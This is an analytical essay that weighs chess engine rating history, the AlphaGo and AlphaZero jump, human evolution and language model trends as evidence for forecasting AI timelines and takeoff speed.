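# Chess engines, human evolution and language model trends as guides to forecasting AI progress

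## The forecasting question and the three sources of evidence

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. In practice, the question is about roughly the next one to five years, the period for which legislators write rules and companies commit money to data centres. No accepted theory of intelligence gives an answer, so forecasters reason from past records. They repeatedly use three: the playing strength of chess and Go programs, the evolution of human intelligence, and the measured improvement of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

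People who know these records well still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion from late November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave around a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance above 50%. Erdil said they differ mainly in how strongly they believe that AI will speed up AI research, a process with very little history to extrapolate from.

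### Timelines and takeoff

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, so a date means little until the forecaster names the level. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists end points ranging from the first system with some particular capability, through the automation of AI research, to the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project mainly uses two milestones, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is reached when AI beats leading experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues expect the first in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and give the second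 a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040 and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but these are different milestones, so the thirteen-year gap doesn't measure how much the two forecasters disagree.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the best-known argument about this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a gradual takeoff, by which he means that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (It now doubles about every 25 years.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, expects a much more abrupt one, lasting between a few hours and a few years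 depending on when one starts counting. A gradual takeoff would give people time to test slightly-less-than-human systems and correct mistakes, whereas a sudden one would require the safety work to be ready beforehand.

The two questions are separate, since a forecaster may expect AI late and suddenly, or soon and gradually, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a timelines forecast of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if superintelligence did arrive in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own criterion.

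Forecasters use chess and evolution mostly for questions about takeoff, because these records show whether improvement passed through the human level smoothly or in a jump. They use language model trends mostly for timelines, because those trends are tied to calendar dates, whereas a curve of chess ratings doesn't show when general AI will arrive.

### The quantities on the charts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same result with less computation. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

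effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress since a base year

If a developer uses ten times the FLOP of a 2020 model, and better methods now need only a fifth of the computation for the same result, effective compute has risen fiftyfold. Effective compute is a useful unit only if new methods act like extra computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, judges that they have acted this way since 2020.

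Loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. If the model assigns probability p to the piece that actually comes next, its error on that piece is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 2.3 when p is 1/10. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute.

Elo ratings measure relative playing strength, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If one player is rated D points above another, the higher-rated player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91.

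A discontinuity is a jump far above what the earlier trend predicted, usually measured in years of progress at the old rate. If the best program in some game has gained 50 Elo points a year and a new one appears 500 points above the trend line, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The size depends on the measure, so the same program might be three years ahead on another scale.

Many of the charts in this debate have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. A quantity that goes 100, 200, 400, 800 in successive years curves upward on an ordinary chart because each step is larger than the last. The base-10 logarithms of those numbers are about 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, so on a logarithmic chart the steps are equal and the line is straight. A straight line on a logarithmic chart means constant percentage growth, in this case 100% a year. Elo is itself logarithmic.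 Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady annual gain in Elo is already exponential growth in those odds.

Dates read off such a line are sensitive to its slope. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. That is ten years if each doubling takes a year, but less than seven years if each takes eight months. With only a few noisy data points, the two slopes can be hard to tell apart.

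### Who reasons from which record

Chess has decades of results on a single scale, from weak play to well past the world champion, which is rare in AI. Programmers were trying throughout to make the engines stronger, much as AI companies try to make their models more useful, so chess is a good place to check whether sustained effort normally yields smooth improvement. Christiano cites chess engines, along with ships, computers and world output, as evidence for gradual progress. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose arguments influenced both Christiano and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, takes a similar view in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), the transcript of an online discussion. He argues that hardware for games and benchmarks has improved continuously and software at a comparable pace, with no single year bringing ten years of gains. Yudkowsky offers AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program,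 as a counterexample.

Evolution is the one process known to have produced general intelligence. Yudkowsky uses it as evidence about takeoff because the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans was short by evolutionary standards but had enormous consequences. Cotra used biology to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. In her 2020 report, she estimated how much computation it would need, based on quantities such as the brain's computing capacity, then calculated when growth in effective compute would supply that much. Her estimate was around the 2050s. Shulman cites neuron counts across species as support for the idea that scale matters in brains as it does in neural networks, but grants that the evidence does not settle it.

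Language models are the most directly relevant source of evidence, since they are the systems whose progress is being forecast. But it has been hard to find a data series long enough to extrapolate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the two sets of scores can't be combined into one trend. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by grading tasks according to how long they take a skilled human. The AI Futures Project built its first forecasting model on METR's series and has since added others, including one for how much AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies.

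Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it cannot do at all, Erdil argued, forecasters should reason from the brain, the available training data and the cost of feedback. The evidence is a series of failed extrapolations. A well-known 2013 economics paper assumed that computers would handle only tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. A 2016 table of what AI could do had no entry for programming, mathematics or question answering, all of them central by 2025. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats future AI as a better version of the current product, but the alternative is far less precise. In Erdil's own calculation, the search for the right training algorithm might need anywhere from about the computation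 already spent, which is at most 10^30 FLOP, to 10^45 FLOP.

### Four tests of an analogue

With enough past cases to choose from, a forecaster can support almost any conclusion. Rationalist writers call the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis", where a reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, and Christiano responds with the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten takes this kind of reasoning to an absurd extreme by arguing that AI will be slow because it sits in a hard case, like a turtle. A forecaster can ask the following four questions about any of the three records without first checking which answer it favours.

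1. *Does a similar process drive progress in both cases?* Christiano's reply to the argument from evolution turns on this. Natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a huge gain in abilities that nothing had been optimising. AI companies work on usefulness directly and should pick up such gains as they go. Trends in language models pass this test more easily than the other two records, provided the process stays the same. It may already be changing. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI models.

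2. *Does the measured quantity map onto the ability of interest?* A smooth line can run underneath an abrupt change. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year: the step from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a minor journal, the step from 66 to 200 transforms society, and the growth rate is the same in both. Loss has this weakness, because nothing in the number itself marks the value at which a model becomes useful. Christiano's answer is that critics should name a measure they do care about, and he will forecast gradual progress on that too. That is a reasonable demand, but it does not supply the missing conversion. The AI Futures Project ran into the same trouble with METR's series: Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it unclear what length of task, if any, would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's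 programmers. There is also the distance between tests and jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that benchmark results greatly overstate the length of task that models can manage in real research work.

3. *How many independent data points are there?* Human-level intelligence evolved once. Chess engines have decades of ratings, but each program inherits ideas and hardware from earlier ones, so fifty annual figures are far fewer than fifty separate trials. Language models are numerous, yet they come from a handful of companies using similar methods, and the individual measurements can be very loose. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, tasks of 12 hours, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Agreement between methods can mislead in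 the same way. Lifland and colleagues offer five simple models that mostly point to 2027, but they name a single METR report about a single company as their biggest source of evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of the data behind it. Forecasters overlap too. When Yudkowsky asked in 2021 how independently Shulman, Christiano and their colleagues at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had reached their views, Cotra replied that few of the organisation's opinions were independent of Shulman's.

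4. *How far beyond the data does the forecast reach?* In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman observed that scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That made him "pretty confident of the next couple", though not of ten more. He expected trends to change, and more so further out. Earlier in the same discussion Yudkowsky had warned that someone who bets on a strong trend gains a little each time it continues and loses much more when it stops. His example was processor clock speed. In 2000 its rise year after year impressed everyone, and that trend later failed, though people could redraw the chart afterwards so that some version of Moore's law carried on. Distance in years can also understate the reach. A forecast for the end of 2027 lies only a year past the latest models, but if it concerns AI that outperforms every human expert, it lies beyond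 any task that METR's method can grade, because the method needs a human who can finish the task.

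## What the record of computer chess shows

With the two players' ratings written as Ra and Rb, the Elo formula gives player A's expected score per game against player B as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A is rated 2800 and B 2400, the exponent is (2400 − 2800)/400 = −1 and E = 1/(1 + 0.1) = 10/11, so the formula predicts a 10–1 score over eleven games. For a gap of 800 points, it predicts 100–1 over 101 games.

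Testers compile rating lists by running the formula in reverse, inferring ratings from results. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, in which a player faces a series of opponents of known strength and receives the rating at which the predicted total score equals the actual one. By the paper's error formula, 100 games between evenly matched players leave a standard error of about 35 points, or less if many of the games are draws. The method fails when one side wins every game. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the LessWrong contributor hippke matched Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the 1990s, against a 2021 version of Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that it is better but not by how much. To compare engines decades apart, testers need a chain of opponents in between.

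Because only differences in rating carry meaning, two lists agree only if someone has tied them to the same players.

### Seven decades of ratings

The early part of the series is the least certain. Alan Turing's chess algorithm existed only on paper. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, note that working out a single move by hand took 15 to 30 minutes. By 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program playing full games on an IBM mainframe. Ten years later MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. Later estimates put Bernstein's program at about 800, a beginner's rating, and the best programs of 1980 at about 2000.

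The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has a systematic rating list that begins in 1984. It played programs against each other in thousands of games on standard hardware at tournament speed, and in 2000 it calibrated the ratings against human players. The list's first ratings are lower than those of the best programs of 1980 because it covered home computers, not mainframes.

| Year-end | Leading program | Hardware | SSDF rating |
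|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz | 1631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz | 2138 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 2418 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | K6-2, 450 MHz | 2607 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2902 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3238 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3221 |
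| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3366 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | Ryzen 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 3573 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.26.3 | RTX 3060 Ti graphics card | 3586 |

The top chess engine rating rose by an average of 54 points a year between 1984 and 2020. AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence for AI forecasting, looked for sudden jumps in the ratings. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* found none between 1984 and 2018 that put the top rating ten or more years ahead of trend. The only jump it describes as notable was in 2008, when the top rating rose 303 points in a year, which put it only about four years ahead of trend.

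Part of the 2008 jump came from new hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the SSDF moved to a faster, four-core machine just when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the move, which leaves roughly 180 for Rybka itself. Two other lists in Grace's data jumped at about the same time without changing hardware, which doesn't fit hippke's later comment that the jump was an artefact of the SSDF list. The leading programs then made no progress for four years. From the end of 2007 to the end of 2016 the top rating rose by 48 points a year, close to the old rate, so someone who checked only once a decade would have seen neither the jump nor the pause.

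The SSDF stopped publishing at the end of 2023, after three years in which the top rating rose by only 13 points. Real progress may have slowed, but Elo also measures strength poorly at this level, because two engines that draw nearly every game get nearly the same rating however well they play. Other lists continue, each on its own scale. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a secondary compilation, gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3653 in March 2026 on one of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). In 2021 the older Stockfish 14 had a rating of 3745 on CCRL's list for faster games. The later rating is lower because the two lists use different scales, not because Stockfish got worse, so the ratings can't be plotted as one trend.

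### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a human beginner at an Elo rating of about 800 and the top of the human range at 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak in 2014. By that definition, machines entered the range in 1957, with Bernstein's program, and left it in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. The crossing took 49 years, or 40 if it ended in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, although winning one six-game match doesn't establish a higher rating. Machines spent almost no time below the range, since the first program able to play a complete game was already about as good as a beginner.

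The evidence for the starting date is weak. The rating of 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. A second unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, before anyone had published a program that could play a full game. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the ratings from the 1950s. In 1984 the best home computer on the Swedish list was rated 1631, slightly above an average player's 1500, and home computers took another 22 years to overtake the best human. Thousands of recorded games support the curve from 1984 onward.

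*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) uses chess as evidence that AI moves gradually from ordinary human skill to the best human skill. Chess programs spent about four decades beating gradually better players. Go programs were following a similar path, and backgammon took about two decades. Machine translation and automated driving, which are harder to measure, also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human expertise. The clearest cases of fast progress through that range were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. Some people expect AI to cross the range almost at once, often because human brains differ so little that a steadily improving machine should quickly get from average ability to genius. But if general ability is a bundle of skills, each crossing the human range slowly and at a different time, the bundle should not cross much faster than its parts.

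Grace also gives a reason why general AI might differ. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of hardware, while her very rough estimate for people is 300 points for each doubling of brain size. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10% and a correlation of roughly 1/3 with intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about seven standard deviations of brain size, which corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence. She converts this to Elo using a figure from a book that does not justify it. She acknowledges that each step is weak, but if something like this estimate holds, a system built more like a brain could cross the human range faster than chess engines did.

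A commenter on the essay raised an objection that seems to me more damaging. Chess champions differ from beginners mostly because they have practised for years. A beginner who studies hard may gain a thousand points with the same brain, so the 2,000-point range reflects training as well as talent. The claim that AI will cross the human range quickly is about the gap between an average mind and a brilliant one with equal training, which could be much smaller. The chess record is therefore good evidence that AI can take decades to go from novice to expert at a specialised task, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence.

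### Separating hardware from software

Chess engines improved because computers got faster and because programmers found better methods. A forecaster needs to know how much each contributed, since the two may not keep improving at the same rates. AI that speeds up programming would mainly increase the contribution from better methods.

Grace's 2013 report covers logic solvers, games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. For each field, she estimates how much of the total improvement faster hardware alone would have produced, and attributes the rest to software. Across the fields, gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and about half of that gain came from hardware.

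The chess estimate depends on how many rating points a faster machine is worth, and Grace's sources disagree about this. According to one older book, an engine needs six times the speed to look one level deeper into the tree of possible moves. Experiments in the 1970s with a program called BELLE found that each extra level added about 200 points below a rating of 2000, and less above it. Together, these figures imply nearly 80 points per doubling of speed below 2000. Later comparisons gave 30 to 60 points per doubling. The book also compares its figure with the historical record and finds that faster hardware could account for all the progress between 1978 and 1989. Grace thought this implausible, because it would mean that programmers had achieved roughly nothing in eleven years. Half is therefore a reasonable estimate of hardware's share of progress, but the evidence is noisy and the true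 share could be somewhat higher or lower.

Thompson and colleagues instead fitted a line. They collected 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and regressed each one's Elo rating on the base-10 logarithm of its computing power. The result was approximately

Elo = 1078 + 242 × log10(computing power)

In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a rating 242 points higher, or about 73 points per doubling, so ratings grew linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Computing power explained 88% of the variation between programs. It grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, which accounts for about 34 (0.14 × 242) of the 37.6 points that programs gained annually. The slope for Go was nearly the same, at 246 points per tenfold increase, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation.

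Chess software improved over the same decades as hardware, so a regression with computing power as its only explanatory variable attributes to hardware any software gains that rose in step with it. The 88% figure therefore does not establish how much of the progress in chess was caused by hardware. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim instead on experiments in which engineers gave a system more computing power and saw it improve, though they add that this evidence may be weaker for chess after 1997. Such experiments show that hardware helps, but not that software contributed only the remaining 12%. The data are also uneven, since ratings before 2006 come from games against humans, gathered from many kinds of record, and later ones come from a championship between computers.

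A more direct test is to run a modern engine on an old machine. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) simulated this with Stockfish 8, a strong engine from 2016. The experiment limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older engines, and matched each speed to the processors of a given year. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's 1997 level, a rating of about 2850, at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a home computer chip from 1994. Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Better software reduced the computation needed by two to three orders of magnitude.

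The following year hippke redid the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of how fast Stockfish ran on old processors. This moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Home computers running the engines of their own day reached that level only in about 2006, so the newer software would have brought the date forward by roughly ten years. The three-year shift from changing the speed conversion is a fair indication of the uncertainty. For some years, the speed assigned to the date could be wrong by a factor of a few. The tests probably overstate Stockfish's strength in that they did not reproduce the small memories of old machines, and understate it in that nobody had tuned Stockfish for those chips.

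The second test also showed that the benefit of extra speed varies. At about 17 million positions per move, halving the computation lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points, a difference too small to measure reliably in 100 games. At about 8,000 positions per move, near the bottom of the range, halving it lowered the rating by 335 points. A single engine's curve therefore flattens as computation grows, whereas the line fitted by Thompson and colleagues stays straight for sixty years. The line probably stays straight because programmers kept rewriting engines to suit the machines of the day, and each new design started on a steeper part of its own curve.

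Christiano addressed this complication in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers, and proposed two matches to separate them. The first measures how little computation a new engine needs to beat an old one at the old engine's level of play. The second measures how much computation the old engine needs to equal the new one at the modern level. If the ratio of computation between the engines is far larger in the second match, much of the apparent software progress was adaptation to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. He also warned that developers of modern engines have used large computers to play and analyse enormous numbers of games. If the knowledge gained that way stays in the engine when it runs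 on an old machine, the test overstates what human researchers achieved.

The failed match with Rebel 6.0 was an attempt at the modern half of this design. hippke instead compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors had become eight times faster over that period. With eight times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points, but it needed 32 times to match Stockfish 13. CCRL put the two versions 379 points apart, while the Stockfish team's own tests put them 631 apart, because games between versions of one engine exaggerate the gap. hippke divided 189 by each figure and concluded that computation explained 30–50% of the progress and algorithms explained the rest.

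That division probably overstates the role of hardware. Both rating gaps appear to compare the two versions on equivalent machines, so they already exclude the effect of faster processors. Someone who replaced both the computer and the program would gain about 379 + 189 = 568 points, a third of them from hardware. The split is similar in doublings, with three from hardware (a factor of 8) and five from software (a factor of 32). The experiment covers only one engine family over eight years, in games of 30 seconds or less, but I still trust it more than the 88% figure because it varies hardware and software separately.

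Over the whole history of computer chess, hardware and software contributed comparable amounts to progress, though software may have contributed more in the last decade. Researchers have since made similar estimates of algorithmic progress in language models.

### Where the analogy is weak

Progress in chess is easy to measure because the rules settle who won and a computer can play thousands of games overnight. Stockfish's developers test changes by running many very short games, and they keep the changes that win. No comparable test exists for good legal advice or a promising research idea. Grace warned in 2013 that progress on easily measured qualities tends to overestimate progress on the ones people care about, partly because developers aim at the measure. On this count, progress in chess should have been faster and smoother than progress on most of what people want from AI.

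The small size of the effort, by contrast, suggests that AI could progress faster than chess engines did. Apart from projects such as IBM's, individuals and small teams did most chess programming. Houdini, the top engine when Grace wrote, had a single author, Robert Houdart, who borrowed ideas from open-source engines. AI companies now spend billions of dollars. If anyone had spent that much on chess engines in 1970, the crossing might have taken much less than 49 years, though faster chips would still have been decades away. Christiano offered a separate prize for a plausible estimate of total investment in chess engines. Without one, the 50 points a year can't be converted into a rate per unit of effort, which is the rate that could carry over to a field with a thousand times the staff.

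Chess engines were superhuman by 2010, but this did not make their developers better researchers. An engine rated 3500 can refute an opening, and its games can serve as training data, but it can't propose a new search algorithm or write the code for one. If AI systems start doing AI research, their skill at it will feed back into the rate of improvement. Chess has no example of this feedback, so we would expect engine strength to rise smoothly through the human level, as it did.

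Chess may also be an unrepresentative choice. In the comments on Christiano's proposal, one reader pointed out that an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress. Problems solved by a single breakthrough have no fifty-year curve to study, so anyone who looks for long, consistent records will find gradual improvement. A related objection was that modern neural networks are too different from older engines. Christiano replied that returns to research in one domain are still some evidence about another. That seems right, provided the other domains were not chosen because their progress was smooth. The next game people usually cite is Go, where AlphaGo's 2016 victory looked far more sudden.

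### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models play chess much worse than engines do, and until recently many could not finish a game. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Each model could ask for the board and a list of legal moves. Only models trained to reason at length before answering scored better than 50%. The others won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 72% because they failed to follow instructions, for example by repeatedly choosing an invalid action. The test therefore measured the ability to follow instructions as much as skill at chess. A few of the best models then played an engine whose strength could be adjusted. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, earned a rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale.

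Other estimates for o3 are far higher. Chessdom (2025) reported a human-equivalent rating of 1686 from Game Arena, a platform where Google runs contests between AI models. Carlsen reportedly guessed about 1200. A spread of 900 points for one model family is plausible because the reasoning settings, prompts and scales differ, but it shows that a trend drawn from different tests could mislead.

The most useful comparison with humans dates from October 2026. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) played general models against eight engines and rated them on the scale of Lichess, another chess site. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale and would on average score about 95% of the points against Gemini. Each model played only 32 games, so each rating has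 a margin of error of about 120 points, and it is uncertain which model is stronger.

Game Arena's newer ratings don't show how models compare with human players. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform has models play each other at chess and nine other games, then fits ratings to the results. The scale puts the weakest model at zero, so a rating only shows how a model compares with the others on the list.

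Language models seem to have moved through the human range faster than engines did. The rating scales don't allow the step from 758 to 2201 to be read as 27 years of progress at the Swedish list's rate, made in about a year. The models' ratings haven't risen steadily either. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, which is higher than every figure above for o3. The same paper tested a chess-trained version of GPT-2, a much earlier language model, described in 2020. It lost every game to the weakest setting of Stockfish by making illegal moves. Progress from that model to 2200 took roughly six years, much less time than engines took to cover the same stretch. Language models had help that the early engines lacked, because people had already written down centuries of games and analysis. A new AI system entering almost any other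 human field will have the same advantage, which weakens the case for expecting another 49-year crossing.

Training aimed at chess closes most of the remaining gap between language models and grandmasters. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports a rating of about 2630 for a language model trained on chess. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a language model to the neural network of a chess engine, and the resulting small model reached 2697 on the Lichess scale. Early in training, a version without the engine's network lost all its games, so the chess skill came largely from that network.

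Dedicated chess engines still play far better than language models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that Stockfish and AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". Yet charts of general AI ability leave these engines out. A serious game of chess takes a person hours, so on a chart of task lengths like METR's, Deep Blue would have sat in 1997 far above where language models were in 2024, even though it could do nothing else that takes a person an hour. Kolasani and colleagues also point out that engines are built for chess and cannot generalise.

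A chart that included chess engines would have shown AI completing hours-long tasks for three decades, even though no computer could have handled an afternoon of ordinary office work. Some critics still find it arbitrary to exclude them, because recent language models also get their best results by using a lot of computation at the time of use, often inside software built for the task, and the boundary between general and specialised systems is blurry.

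## Whether AlphaGo and AlphaZero broke the trend

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. The best Go programs of 2015 played at the level of strong amateurs. Chess programs took decades to make a comparable improvement, so AlphaGo, Yudkowsky's counterexample, looks like a jump over most of the human range. Astral Codex Ten agrees that it was a discontinuous improvement. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued online about the size of the jump in September 2021, and Christiano's estimate roughly doubled during the discussion.

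### Learned evaluation, self-play and tree search

Go has too many lines of play for a program to examine them all. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programmers dealt with the same problem by writing an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position from features such as material and king safety. Nobody managed to write a good one for Go. The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of semi-random games from a position and uses the results to decide which moves to explore further.

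AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, KGS, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself, then trained the value network on 30 million positions from such self-play games. During a game, the search starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

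Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier visits to the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of earlier visits. The search therefore tries a move with a high P early. The move's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search keeps returning to it only if the results are good. AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

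DeepMind's next major version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started a single network from random play and trained it to minimise

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the network's predicted result v and the actual result z. The second penalises the gap between its move probabilities p and the probabilities π from the tree search, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, the network improves as it is trained to match the search, and a better network then makes the next search stronger.

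AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, was a more general version. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), giving it only the rules and training a separate copy for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. One such chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many.

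### How many years ahead of schedule

Christiano first measured progress in "stones", meaning the difference in strength between neighbouring amateur ranks. DeepMind equates one rank with about 230 Elo points. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached 4 or 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, in 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 was four or five stones stronger than that, which is close to the trend. The best later version was about eight stones stronger still. Christiano judged that this version was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend and attributed about three of those stones to extra computing power. He suggested that it was six years ahead of schedule, or five after allowing for inflated ratings.

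Yudkowsky distrusted the unit and said that the obvious measure was Elo, so Christiano redid the sum:

1. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind rated its best system about 3,200 points above "the 2012 system". That is 3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress.
2. Five years had passed between 2012 and 2017, which leaves 11.
3. At least two years' worth came from better hardware during play, which leaves 9 at most.
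4. Ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences near the top, so the answer was perhaps 7 to 9.

He then added that his best guess was probably ten years. AI Impacts looked for a jump of that size in the chess ratings and did not find one. The estimate had doubled without any new data, mostly because of a more careful conversion to Elo and a smaller deduction for hardware, which shows how rough it is.

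The labels in Christiano's calculation are also imprecise. He called the top system AlphaZero, but the rating belongs to AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. In Go, AlphaZero played only a three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, winning 60 games out of 100, and Silver and colleagues note that they did not repeat the training used for the strongest versions, which was a hundred times longer. The baseline's label is inaccurate too. The gap of 3,200 matches the distance to Crazy Stone, a commercial program, and DeepMind tested a version from 2015.

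| Program | Date | Hardware during play | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone, in years at 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 32 CPUs | 1929 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 | 16 |

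With a 2015 baseline, only about two years had passed instead of five. The lead is then 14 years before the deduction for hardware and 12 after it, so correcting the date makes the jump bigger. Starting from the actual programs of 2012 gives a similar result. They were one or two ranks weaker than Crazy Stone, which widens the gap by 230 to 460 points and leaves a lead of 10 to 12 years after the same deductions.

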